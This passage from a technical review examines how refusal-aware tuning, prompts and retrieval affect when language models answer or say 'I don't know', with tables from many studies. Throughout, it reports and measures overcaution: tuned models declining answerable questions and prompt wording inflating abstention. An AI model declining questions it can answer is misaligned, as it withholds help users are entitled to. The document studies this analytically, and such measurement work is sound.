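| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 (0.45–0.60) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 (0.41–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 (0.36–0.49) |
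| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 (0.30–0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 (0.19–0.37) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 71% | 0.15 (0.06–0.23) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 (0.03–0.20) |

The index depended more on the model's developer than on its size, and accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Claude 3.5 Haiku tied for the highest index while answering 2% of questions correctly, so a high index does not mean a model is useful. The estimates can also be unreliable. For Gemma-3-12B, the paper reports an index of 0.25 with an interval of −0.07 to 0.19, which does not contain the estimate.

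In the forced pass, the grader marks a reply wrong if the model still abstains when told to answer. Most general models rarely do this, but a model with heavy refusal-aware tuning might. Its over-refusals would then look like justified abstentions and raise the index, so testers should report how often the model abstains in the forced pass.

### Errors in counting abstentions

All these measures require a person or program to decide whether a reply is an abstention. The simplest method searches for fixed phrases, and its errors can distort a comparison. Shen and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of synthetic facts, then counted abstentions by phrase matching and by human judgement. For the LoRA version, phrase matching found abstention on 22% of test questions and human judges on 13%. For a version trained with extra examples mixed in to reduce forgetting, the figures were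 38% and 49%. The gap between the versions was 16 points by phrase matching but 36 by human judgement.

Phrase matching can miss abstentions. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), the original search for "I can't" missed replies with a curly apostrophe. Phrase matching can also count replies that aren't abstentions. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) describes replies that begin with an objection and then answer anyway, so the researchers searched for an answer before searching for a refusal. A trained classifier may do better. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), one agreed with human labels on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching, although the replies concerned safety refusals.

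Language models used as judges also make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their judge on replies that humans had labelled. It was right 88% of the time and identified 83% of abstentions. Its prompt also stated whether the question called for abstention, which could bias its verdict towards the expected behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked 300 of their judge's verdicts and found 91% agreement with humans. Of the 27 errors, 25 denied credit to correct answers, so the judge probably overstated risk. But agreement was between 90% and 92% at each training stage, so this bias should have little effect on comparisons between stages.

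Judges also need a rule for mixed replies, such as one that admits ignorance and then guesses. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention. The judge in *AbstentionBench* may count an answer with enough caveats as an abstention, whereas the judge used by Zhang, Wang and colleagues marks a hedged wrong guess as wrong. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions about images, gives each reply a main label and separately flags those that contain both a refusal and an attempted answer, so that a change in style isn't mistaken for a change in abstention.

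### Labels from the old model

Even a perfect judge cannot correct an outdated list of what the model knows. An and Xu call a question known if the original model answered it correctly and unknown otherwise. They then sort the tuned model's replies into five groups:

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown before | no entry | N₄ | N₅ |

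From these counts they calculate two F1 scores, each of which combines precision and recall:

F1_ans = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F1_abs = 2N₅ / (N₃ + N₄ + 2N₅)

F1_ans measures how well the model still answers known questions, and F1_abs measures how well it abstains on unknown ones. Their harmonic mean, F1_rel, is low if either score is low. It replaces an older reliability score that could reward guessing. On a set of entirely unknown questions, a model that always abstained scored 0 on the older measure, while one that answered half of them wrongly scored 0.25.

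The table omits questions the model has learned to answer. In the 1,000-question example, this excludes 50 questions, and the remaining 950 give an F1_ans of 0.84, an F1_abs of 0.74 and an F1_rel of 0.79. More than a tenth of the questions must also have been omitted from An and Xu's own results on ParaRel, because their method raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's correct answers from 48.8% to 59.4%. They acknowledge that the scores are suitable only for evaluating alignment methods, when the tester knows what the model knew beforehand.

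The problem grows when later training changes what the model knows. As the customer-records example showed, an old list of unknown questions can hide a mismatch. It can also make learning look like a loss of abstention. If a model that abstained on all 400 of its unknown questions learns to answer 100 of them, its abstention rate on the list falls to 75%. And if the model abstains on a fact it has forgotten, that justified abstention counts as an over-refusal under the old labels. G_dis has the same weakness because abstention is scored against the original model's answers. The Refusal Index avoids it by taking both passes from the same version of the model.

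### A minimum set of measurements

A before-and-after comparison should use the same questions, prompts and sampling settings for both versions of the model. It needs at least:

1. Separate abstention rates for unanswerable and answerable questions.
2. Forced answers from both versions to every question they decline, to separate justified abstentions from over-refusals using each version's current knowledge. Any abstentions in this pass need their own count.
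3. Coverage and risk for each version, with a comparison at the lower of the two coverages. A risk of 17.9% on 700 answers has a 95% margin of about 3 points either way, so small differences need more questions.
4. A table of how each question's outcome changed, including newly learned and newly broken answers.
5. A measure of how well abstention follows ignorance, such as the Refusal Index, with its interval. Pan and colleagues estimate that the index needs about 25% more questions than accuracy on answered questions to be equally stable.
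6. Human labels for a sample of replies from both versions, to check whether the automatic judge makes the same errors on each.

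## Testing transfer to new subject areas

Developers can test a model only on subjects they have questions for, but users will ask about many others. If abstention is a general skill, a model tuned on geography questions should also decline medical questions it can't answer correctly. But a model that has only learned which geography questions to decline may answer medical questions it should decline, or decline nearly all of them.

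### The claim that abstention is a general skill

To test their claim that abstention is a general skill, Zhang and colleagues divided the subjects of ParaRel and of MMLU in half, trained on questions from one half and tested on both. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same questions and correct answers but no statements of certainty. These are the average-precision scores on the held-out subjects:

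| Base model | ParaRel: R-Tuning | ParaRel: ordinary | MMLU: R-Tuning | MMLU: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 | 77.41 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary tuning in four of these six comparisons, and in all six on the subjects used for training. Its two largest leads on new subjects were with LLaMA-13B. The lead on ParaRel is partly due to a poor result for ordinary tuning, which scored 14 points lower with LLaMA-13B than with the 7-billion-parameter model.

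On HaluEval, the only test set from outside the five-dataset training mixture, R-Tuning also had higher average precision than ordinary tuning.

Average precision does not isolate abstention, however. To calculate it, a tester sorts a model's answers from most to least confident, notes at each right answer what share of the answers so far are right, and averages these shares. Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right, and its two wrong answers rank third and eighth in confidence. Its average precision is 85, although its confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Another model gets three of ten right and ranks them first, third and fifth. Its average precision is 76, although its AUROC is 0.86. A higher score on new subjects may therefore mean only that the model knows more about them.

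The measure also depends on the model's degree of confidence, not on whether it chose to answer or abstain by completing the sentence with "sure" or "unsure". A model that output "unsure" after every answer could still score 100 if its confidence was slightly higher for the right answers than for the wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the version of R-Tuning that replaces answers on three sets of unanswerable questions. LLaMA-7B declined 95% to 99% of them, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary tuning. But the researchers reported no over-refusal rate with these figures, and replacement training can make a model abstain on most questions, so a general tendency to abstain could explain much of the result.

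### Evidence of poor transfer

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 existing ways to make a model abstain, including the replacement form of refusal-aware tuning, using Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT. With ChatGPT on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the tuned model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 75.1% of questions, the best result of any method.

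Nevertheless, Feng and colleagues concluded that methods that must learn from a separate set of questions generalize less well across subject areas. Later work, including *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), cites their study as evidence that tuning in particular transfers poorly. But the study's conclusion also covers confidence thresholds and probes, which leave the model's weights unchanged, so the weakness may come from fitting any decision rule to one set of questions.

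*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes counts that allow a closer look. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, where each question is about a particular period and comes with a long document. The answer to "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974?" is Pierre Fabre. The same question about 1966 to 1967 has no answer, so the model should write "No Answer". The labels depend on the document rather than on what the model knows, so the experiment tests whether a model detects missing information.

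The researchers then tested the models on 3,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test that doesn't focus on dates. The passage contained no answer to 1,531 of the questions, and the other 1,469 were answerable. The table shows results for the models trained on the easier half of TimeQA. The percentages and last column are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | Difference |
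|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 1,266 (83%) | 1,047 (71%) | 11 points |
| 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 (69%) | 665 (45%) | 23 points |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 (0.7%) | 4 (0.3%) | 0.4 points |
| 7B, untrained | 193 (13%) | 19 (1%) | 11 points |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,062 (69%) | 330 (22%) | 47 points |

The fall from 1,266 correct abstentions to 11 reflects little loss of skill, because the untrained model also declined 71% of the questions it should have answered. After reinforcement learning, the model went from declining most questions to answering nearly all of them. For example, one passage listed the Bowl of Hygieia among the symbols of pharmacy and noted its use in the Netherlands. When asked which country no longer uses it, the trained model replied "Netherlands".

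Supervised fine-tuning transferred much better. The 7B model's correct abstentions rose from 193 to 1,062, while its false abstentions rose by only 311. Even the 1.5B model improved, because its false abstentions fell more than its correct abstentions did. The SQuAD results for supervised fine-tuning show considerable transfer, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalize to new domains.

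The results on MMLU and HellaSwag support their conclusion better. The researchers made 240 questions in each set unanswerable by removing the correct option. After the same supervised training, the 7B model declined only 42 of these on MMLU and 33 on HellaSwag, up from 17 and 7. It also wrongly declined 92 of the roughly 1,760 answerable questions on MMLU and 134 of a similar number on HellaSwag. SQuAD resembles the training task, since the model has to notice that a passage lacks the answer. In the other two sets it has to reject every option, so the task changes along with the subject. A change of question format can alter abstention even when the subject stays the same.

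The reward helps explain why reinforcement learning encouraged guessing. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, an exactly right answer scored 2 and a correct abstention scored 1. A wrong guess scored 0, or slightly more if its words overlapped with the right answer. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward only when the question is more than twice as likely to be unanswerable as the model's answer is to be exactly right. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so this would seldom be true unless the model could recognize those questions well.

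### A reward designed for abstention

*Abstain-R1* used a reward that penalizes needless abstention and also scores the explanation that follows an abstention. Each reply earns 1 point for correct formatting, plus:

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | "I don't know" with a correct explanation | "I don't know" with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
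| Unanswerable question | not possible | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

A correct explanation identifies what makes the question unanswerable, such as an undefined variable in an equation. During training, a small model judged whether the explanation matched a reference.

This reward does not teach a model to abstain when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, because a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. The results therefore show how well a model transfers its ability to recognize flawed or incomplete questions.

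The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples from 12 datasets, covering mathematics, medicine, ethics, reading and other areas. They then applied reinforcement learning using only mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. They tested the model on Abstain-Test, which draws on the same source datasets as the fine-tuning, and on two benchmarks not used in training.

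| Test | Abstains on unanswerable: before | Abstains on unanswerable: after | Abstains on answerable: before | Abstains on answerable: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% | 68.1% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA (unseen) | 30.0% | 40.1% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| SelfAware (unseen) | 82.3% | 91.4% | not reported | not reported |

The difference between the two abstention rates grew by 57 points on Abstain-Test but by only 9 on Abstain-QA. SelfAware adds little evidence, because the base model already abstained on most of its unanswerable questions and the researchers did not report abstentions on the answerable ones.

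Nearly all of the gain on Abstain-QA came from PopQA, which asks about people, places and other entities. The difference grew by 21 points on PopQA, but by only 2 on questions about Carnatic music, a specialized subject, and by less than 2 on MMLU. The paper's text describes a rise in abstention on unanswerable MMLU questions, but its numbers show a slight fall, from 15.0% to 14.6%.

Results also varied among the familiar subjects of Abstain-Test. In mathematics, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 6% to 69%, and false abstention fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. In world knowledge, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 20.5% to 58.5%, but false abstention nearly doubled, from 21.5% to 39%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 5.5 points. Mathematics had by far the most training examples, including all of those used for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning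 itself partly determines how much training on unanswerable mathematics helps with factual questions.

### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A model can fail in a new subject even if it still separates the questions it should answer from those it should decline. Suppose a model gives each question an abstention score and abstains when the score exceeds 0.5. A developer chose this threshold using geography questions. These invented scores show what could happen in two new subjects:

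| Subject | Scores on questions it should decline | Scores on questions it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Law | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Medicine | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |

The ranking is perfect in every subject, with an AUROC of 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model answers every law question, including the three it should decline, and declines every medical question. Thresholds of 0.3 for law and 0.8 for medicine would correct every decision without further training.

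Refusal-aware tuning leaves this threshold implicit in the model's weights. The model writes "I don't know" when that reply is more probable than an answer, so the developer sees the decision but not the score. The developer can recover a score by measuring the probability of the abstention phrase, which is easiest if the training data use one fixed phrase.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, observed this kind of failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small added network to alter its activations so that the model could either answer or say that it could not. They trained it on questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. They then tested it on HellaSwag and on αNLI, where the task is to choose the explanation that best fits two observations. They had replaced the relevant text with unrelated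 text in a quarter of the test cases, so the right response in those cases was to abstain.

On HellaSwag, the system responded correctly in 68.2% of cases and declined 27% of the questions it should have answered. When Luo and colleagues moved the threshold so that the system abstained on the quarter of cases with the highest abstention scores, correct responses rose to 74.4%. On αNLI, the same adjustment raised them from 73.3% to 81.0%. Across their tests, the trained score had an AUROC between 0.918 and 0.970, so it ranked the cases well even where the original decisions were poor.

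Resetting the threshold did not make the training worthwhile in the new subjects. The researchers gave the unaltered model a prompt with a "cannot answer" option and set its threshold the same way. It responded correctly in 78.4% of cases on HellaSwag and 81.5% on αNLI, slightly better than the trained system on both. The researchers attribute the transfer loss to the decision rule and to worse answers, not to the abstention score.

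The cases in this experiment may have been unusually easy to rank. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that replacing text leaves surface traces that a model could detect without judging whether it had enough information. The reset also relied on knowing that one case in four called for abstention. A company entering a new subject would need to estimate that share, usually from a labelled sample.

In another experiment, the researchers used human answerability labels and trained the model only to judge whether a passage contained enough information. With LoRA, accuracy averaged 91% on the training dataset and 69% on others. They also tested a fixed score, calculated from the average difference in activations between answerable and unanswerable cases, and its accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 80.2%. However, they reset the threshold on each new dataset for the fixed score but not for LoRA. The fixed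 score therefore transfers well with a new threshold, but the comparison doesn't show how much of LoRA's loss came from ranking answerable and unanswerable cases poorly and how much came from keeping the old threshold.

Zhou's SQuAD counts are also consistent with large threshold changes. If the hidden scores of answerable and unanswerable questions follow normal distributions with equal spread, each pair of abstention rates gives a rough AUROC. For the 7B model, it is about 0.78 before supervised fine-tuning and 0.81 after. Most of the rise in correct abstentions, from 13% to 69%, would then come from a greater overall tendency to abstain. For the 1.5B model, the estimate is 0.61 before reinforcement learning and 0.59 after, although the second figure rests on only 15 abstentions. Under this assumption, neither form of training much changed how well the scores separate answerable from unanswerable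 questions.

### Weighing the explanations

Whether abstention transfers to a new subject area probably depends more on the kind of ignorance involved than on the subject itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested this with simple factual questions on LLaMA-3-8B, separating two kinds of wrong answer. In a detached error, the answer barely depends on the person or thing in the question, as when a model guesses a common name for an obscure person's father. In an associated error, the model draws on what it has learned about that person or thing but still answers incorrectly.

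They trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced detached errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with detached errors and 28% of those with associated errors. But it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from right answers. When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of questions with associated errors and 23.5% of those with detached errors.

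A new threshold would not solve this problem. The best classifier trained on LLaMA's activations separated detached errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. Associated errors made up 1% of responses about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% of responses about those with the most. A model trained to abstain on obscure people may therefore fail on famous ones, even if every question is about biography.

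More varied training data seem to help mainly by improving the abstention threshold. Luo and colleagues replaced half of their 2,000 MuSiQue training examples with αNLI examples. False abstentions on HellaSwag, which was not in the training data, fell from 27% to 10%. Correct responses reached 74.4%, the same as when the model was trained on MuSiQue alone and its threshold was then reset. Adding αNLI therefore made the reset unnecessary but produced no further gain. R-Tuning's results with a five-dataset mixture can't confirm this effect, because average precision doesn't measure where a model sets its threshold.

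Larger models transferred better in several of these studies. In Luo's experiments, a 1.5B version trained on αNLI abstained on 8% of the HellaSwag cases where it should have, compared with 85% for the 7B version. Zhou's 7B model also gained more from supervised fine-tuning than the 1.5B model did. But the 7B model probably ranked the SQuAD questions better even before training, so larger models may have a better starting point rather than better transfer. The models in these training experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, except for Feng's larger ones, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

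A larger share of abstention examples makes a model abstain more often, but there is little evidence that it improves ranking. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, Zhou's 1.5B model abstained on 38% of the unanswerable TimeQA test questions and 9% of the answerable ones after reinforcement learning. When the share was 50%, it abstained on every test question. Changing the reward can have a similar effect. When *Abstain-R1* removed the penalty for needless abstention, correct abstention on Abstain-Test rose from 68% to 82% and false abstention rose from 20% to 36%, so the difference between the two rates hardly changed.

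### Tests that separate the explanations

Most of these studies changed the subject, the question format and the kind of ignorance at the same time. A test can identify the cause only if it changes one of them while holding the others fixed:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of ignorance | Unknown or unanswerable questions; obscure or well-known subjects | Subject area, format, model and share of abstentions | AUROC falls on a new kind of question but not in a new subject area |
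| Variety of training data | Number of subject areas in training | Number of examples and share of abstentions | Decisions in held-out areas improve as areas are added |
| Model size | Size within one model family | Questions and training method | Tuning raises AUROC in held-out areas more for larger models |
| Share of abstention examples | Share of examples labelled "I don't know" | Number of examples, subject areas and model | Both abstention rates change but AUROC does not |

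In the size test, developers must rebuild the labels for each model, because a larger model will know more of the answers. Otherwise, the test would also measure the over-refusal that Cheng and colleagues found when they trained one model on labels made for another.

To test a tuned model in a new subject, a developer should first collect forced answers from it. The developer can then measure AUROC, the two abstention rates at the original threshold, and the same rates at a new threshold chosen on a separate labelled sample. If AUROC is high but the model makes poor decisions about when to abstain at the original threshold, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC is low, the model needs training examples of the kind it misses, or a different confidence score.

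Researchers should run the same test on the untrained model, using a prompt that permits abstention and a threshold adjusted for that model. Without that comparison, Luo's trained system would have appeared to transfer well.

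## Testing transfer to new question formats and prompts

A change of question format needs to be tested separately from a change of subject. When Zhou, Jin and colleagues moved their model from TimeQA to MMLU, both changed at once. A tester can isolate the format by asking about the same fact in different ways. For example, "Where is Lion Air headquartered?" can become a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false claim, one line of a company profile, or a question with documents attached.

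A question's format can change whether a model can answer it, as well as whether the model abstains. A model that cannot recall the answer "Jakarta" may still pick it from a list, so it may be right to abstain on the open-ended question and answer the multiple-choice one.

Small changes to multiple-choice formats affect how often models guess. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right answer from a set of items and tested eleven models in three formats. One format added an instruction permitting "none", another listed "none" as an option, and the third pooled the answers to several questions in one longer list. With the instruction, the models gave false answers on 12% to 97.5% of items, and each model's rate fell between its rates in the other two formats.

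### Removing permission to say "I don't know"

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learned abstention depends on an instruction in the prompt. They fine-tuned a model on data in which half the prompts told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and half did not. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero.

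The researchers conclude that the model's abstention depended heavily on the instruction. This is surprising because half of the training prompts had also lacked it. They may have used reinforcement learning, the paper's main method, in which case a model that never abstained without the instruction would never have been rewarded for doing so. Alternatively, the training prompts without the instruction may have had ordinary answers as targets, which would have taught the model to abstain only when the instruction was present. The paper does not describe those targets, so readers cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

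The paper also does not name the model, the test set or the tuning method for this experiment, or give a false abstention rate. Because the experiment used a single setup, it cannot show whether a larger share of prompts without the instruction, or more varied wording, would have broken the link. The test used unanswerable questions, so it provides no direct evidence about unknown ones.

Some methods deliberately include a cue, such as the confidence level that Cheng and colleagues put before each question. The original R-Tuning asks "Are you sure…" after each answer, and a product that omits this question may get no statement of certainty.

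Wang and colleagues recommend using the system prompt, the standing text a developer places before a conversation, to explicitly instruct the model to admit ignorance. This is sensible if the developer controls that text, but giving a model a way to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer.

### Abstention caused by the prompt

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback by adding "Unknown" to the permitted answers. They used fifteen models across ten experimental settings, with three commercial models in the main comparison. They took 500 answerable items from each of two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO, in which the model must decide whether a conclusion is true or false given some facts. They also used 500 items from each of four exam-style sets with four options per question.

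| Model | FLD: accuracy before → after | FLD: chose "Unknown" | FOLIO: accuracy before → after | FOLIO: chose "Unknown" | Four-option sets: highest "Unknown" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0% → 75.4% | 19.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0% → 79.2% | 15.4% | 7.4% |

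On the true-or-false items, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the four-option questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

The researchers then tried to separate the effect of the prompt from real uncertainty:

- They changed the wording. Synonyms such as "Indeterminate" made no significant difference. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.
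- They changed the layout. Labelling the answers A, B and C changed the rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to another position changed it by at most 4.1.
- They removed the option and asked again. On the items where the models had abstained, they now answered 66.1% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.
- They added 600 items whose facts do not settle the conclusion. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of these, so they were not choosing it indiscriminately.

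Ling and colleagues use the forced answers to estimate how many abstentions hid a known answer. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share α of the items and guesses evenly on the rest. Its forced accuracy is then:

P = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2P − 1

With P at 66.1%, α is about 32%. This estimate assumes that each item is either known or a coin toss. A model that was 66% sure of every item would have the same forced accuracy without firmly knowing any of them, and its abstentions would reflect real uncertainty.

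The models also did not abstain at random. Based on the averages, they were right on about 91% of the items they still answered, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything.

Adding "Unknown" also changes the task, because in these logic datasets it is a proper label meaning that the facts do not settle the conclusion. A model that fails to find a long proof may therefore choose it through a reasoning error. This would help explain why the rate rose with the number of proof steps, and why the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the question being unanswerable. But the rate sometimes exceeded 20% even for proofs of one to three steps, so difficulty does not fully explain it.

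Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to strengthen the effect in small models. The smaller instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" more often than their base versions, but the gap largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The study did not compare models before and after refusal-aware tuning, so it does not show whether this tuning makes the effect worse.

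### Adding retrieved documents

Many products search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The right response then depends on both the model's knowledge and the documents. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, distinguish four combinations:

| | A document contains the answer | The documents are irrelevant |
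|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from memory |
| Model does not know the answer | Answer from the document | Abstain |

In an example from Zhou, Huang and colleagues, a model knows that the 2022 Winter Olympics ended on February 20. It should still give that date if the retrieved text covers only a bobsled event at those Games. If the model does not know who won the 2022 Citrus Bowl, it should answer "Kentucky" when the retrieved text names the winner and abstain when the text describes a different game.

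The researchers compared the untuned Qwen-2.5-7B with a version trained by the replacement form of R-Tuning and several versions trained by in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents in the training prompts. One of these, ICFT(n), had only irrelevant documents in its training prompts. It was trained to give the correct answer if the model already knew it and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The figures below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

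| Documents in the prompt | Model | Known: right | Known: wrong | Known: declined | Unknown: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned | 78% | 22% | 0% | 5% |
| None | R-Tuning | 56% | 34% | 11% | 28% |
| None | ICFT(n) | 71% | 25% | 4% | 17% |
| Ten irrelevant | Untuned | 14% | 50% | 36% | 37% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 14% | 18% | 68% | 76% |
| Ten irrelevant | ICFT(n) | 57% | 16% | 27% | 58% |

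Irrelevant documents made the R-tuned model decline most questions, whether it knew the answer or not. The gap between its abstention rates on known and unknown questions shrank from 17 points to 8. It gave far fewer wrong answers to known questions than the untuned model, but no more correct ones. ICFT(n) kept a gap of 31 points and answered four times as many known questions correctly.

ICFT(n) did worse when the documents were useful. With one relevant document among ten, it declined to answer 23% of all questions, although the answer was in the prompt. Its overall accuracy was 78.7%, while the untuned model declined none and scored 86.3%. The researchers suggest that the tuned models tend to ignore helpful documents on questions they could not answer from memory.

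Other training mixtures instead produced models that declined too rarely. Two versions whose targets were always correct answers never declined in these tests, even when all ten documents were irrelevant. A version that combined the ICFT(n) examples with examples containing both relevant and irrelevant documents declined only 6% of questions when all ten were irrelevant. In-context fine-tuning can therefore reduce over-refusal, but the result depends on which documents are paired with which targets in the training data.

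Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tried a separate check that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to determine whether it should answer from memory, answer from the documents or abstain. With ten irrelevant documents, this check raised ICFT(n)'s overall accuracy from 62.0% to 72.9% and lowered over-refusal from 27.0% to 17.6%. They chose the check's thresholds on a separate labelled set, and the gain might not hold with other document collections.

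For models without special abstention training, studies disagree on whether retrieval helps. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft. An old copy of the game's wiki contained the answers to 700 questions, and another 300 concerned later additions. On those 300, the models correctly abstained an average of 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. The rate fell to 46.4% when the models could request up to two more rounds.

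Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search lowered nine models' average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7% and raised their average accuracy on answerable ones from 55.5% to 68.8%. The unanswerable questions included "How many eggs do tigers lay?", which has a false premise that a model can spot without searching.

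Differences in question type probably explain much of the disagreement. In *DeclineCraft*, the retrieved pages can show what is missing. When asked about copper horse armor, Gemma 4 31B noted that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. For a question with a false premise, search mostly adds related material that a model can turn into an answer. Xie and colleagues also allowed up to ten searches, and extra rounds of searching reduced abstention in both studies.

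*DeclineCraft* also included three models tuned to abstain. With retrieval, Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All three tuned models were on or near the best trade-off between answering and abstaining that other models had already reached. Tuning made them more cautious without improving that trade-off. The researchers also changed the prompt template for one of the three, Abstain-R1, so some of its shift may come from the prompt.

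Extra text around a question can also affect abstention. Thakur and colleagues began each question with a short story about a player. Removing the story raised correct abstention in all ten models they tested with retrieval. Removing it also changed the search query, so better retrieval may explain part of the gain.

### From short answers to long ones

Abstention is harder in long answers because a model must mark one fact as unknown while stating others. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired about 4,000 requests for long answers with more than 20,000 short questions about the same facts. One such request might ask for an introduction to *The Godfather* that includes its director, release date and awards. A fact counted as unknown if the model failed the matching short question all five times.

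They trained two models to express uncertainty, using either short or long answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, which makes the better of two replies more probable than the worse one. In the table, the combined score is the share of all facts that the model either knew and stated correctly or did not know and marked as uncertain.

| Model | Trained on | Unknown marked uncertain: short | Unknown marked uncertain: long | Combined score: short | Combined score: long |
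|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | No extra training | 2.4% | 1.1% | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | Short answers | 38.6% | 13.4% | 63.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Long answers | 71.3% | 40.7% | 65.0% | 51.1% |
| Mistral-7B | No extra training | 3.5% | 2.2% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Short answers | 45.8% | 10.8% | 64.1% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Long answers | 58.1% | 37.8% | 60.8% | 52.0% |

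Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones but not the reverse. The combined scores support this, since training on short answers produced no gain on long ones. But training on long answers also did little to improve Llama3's long answers. Although the trained model marked many more unknown facts as uncertain, the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%.

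Every test prompt in *UNCLE* included an explicit request to express uncertainty, so the results cannot show whether either model would admit ignorance in a long answer without being asked.

Wang and colleagues report better transfer. After their main training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the requests in a difficult biography test. They attribute this to caution learned on short-answer questions. But the training data also included long answers, which earned the accuracy reward only if every claim was supported. That reward could have taught the model to decline, so the result is weak evidence of transfer from short-answer questions.

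### Other languages and longer conversations

No published experiment appears to tune a model to abstain in one language and then test it on the same facts in another. Zhou, Huang and colleagues used both Chinese and English, but they tested Qwen in Chinese and Llama in English, so language and model changed together. *MKA* (2025) uses agreement between languages to decide when to abstain, and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) also presents a method for producing abstention. Neither tests whether tuned abstention transfers between languages.

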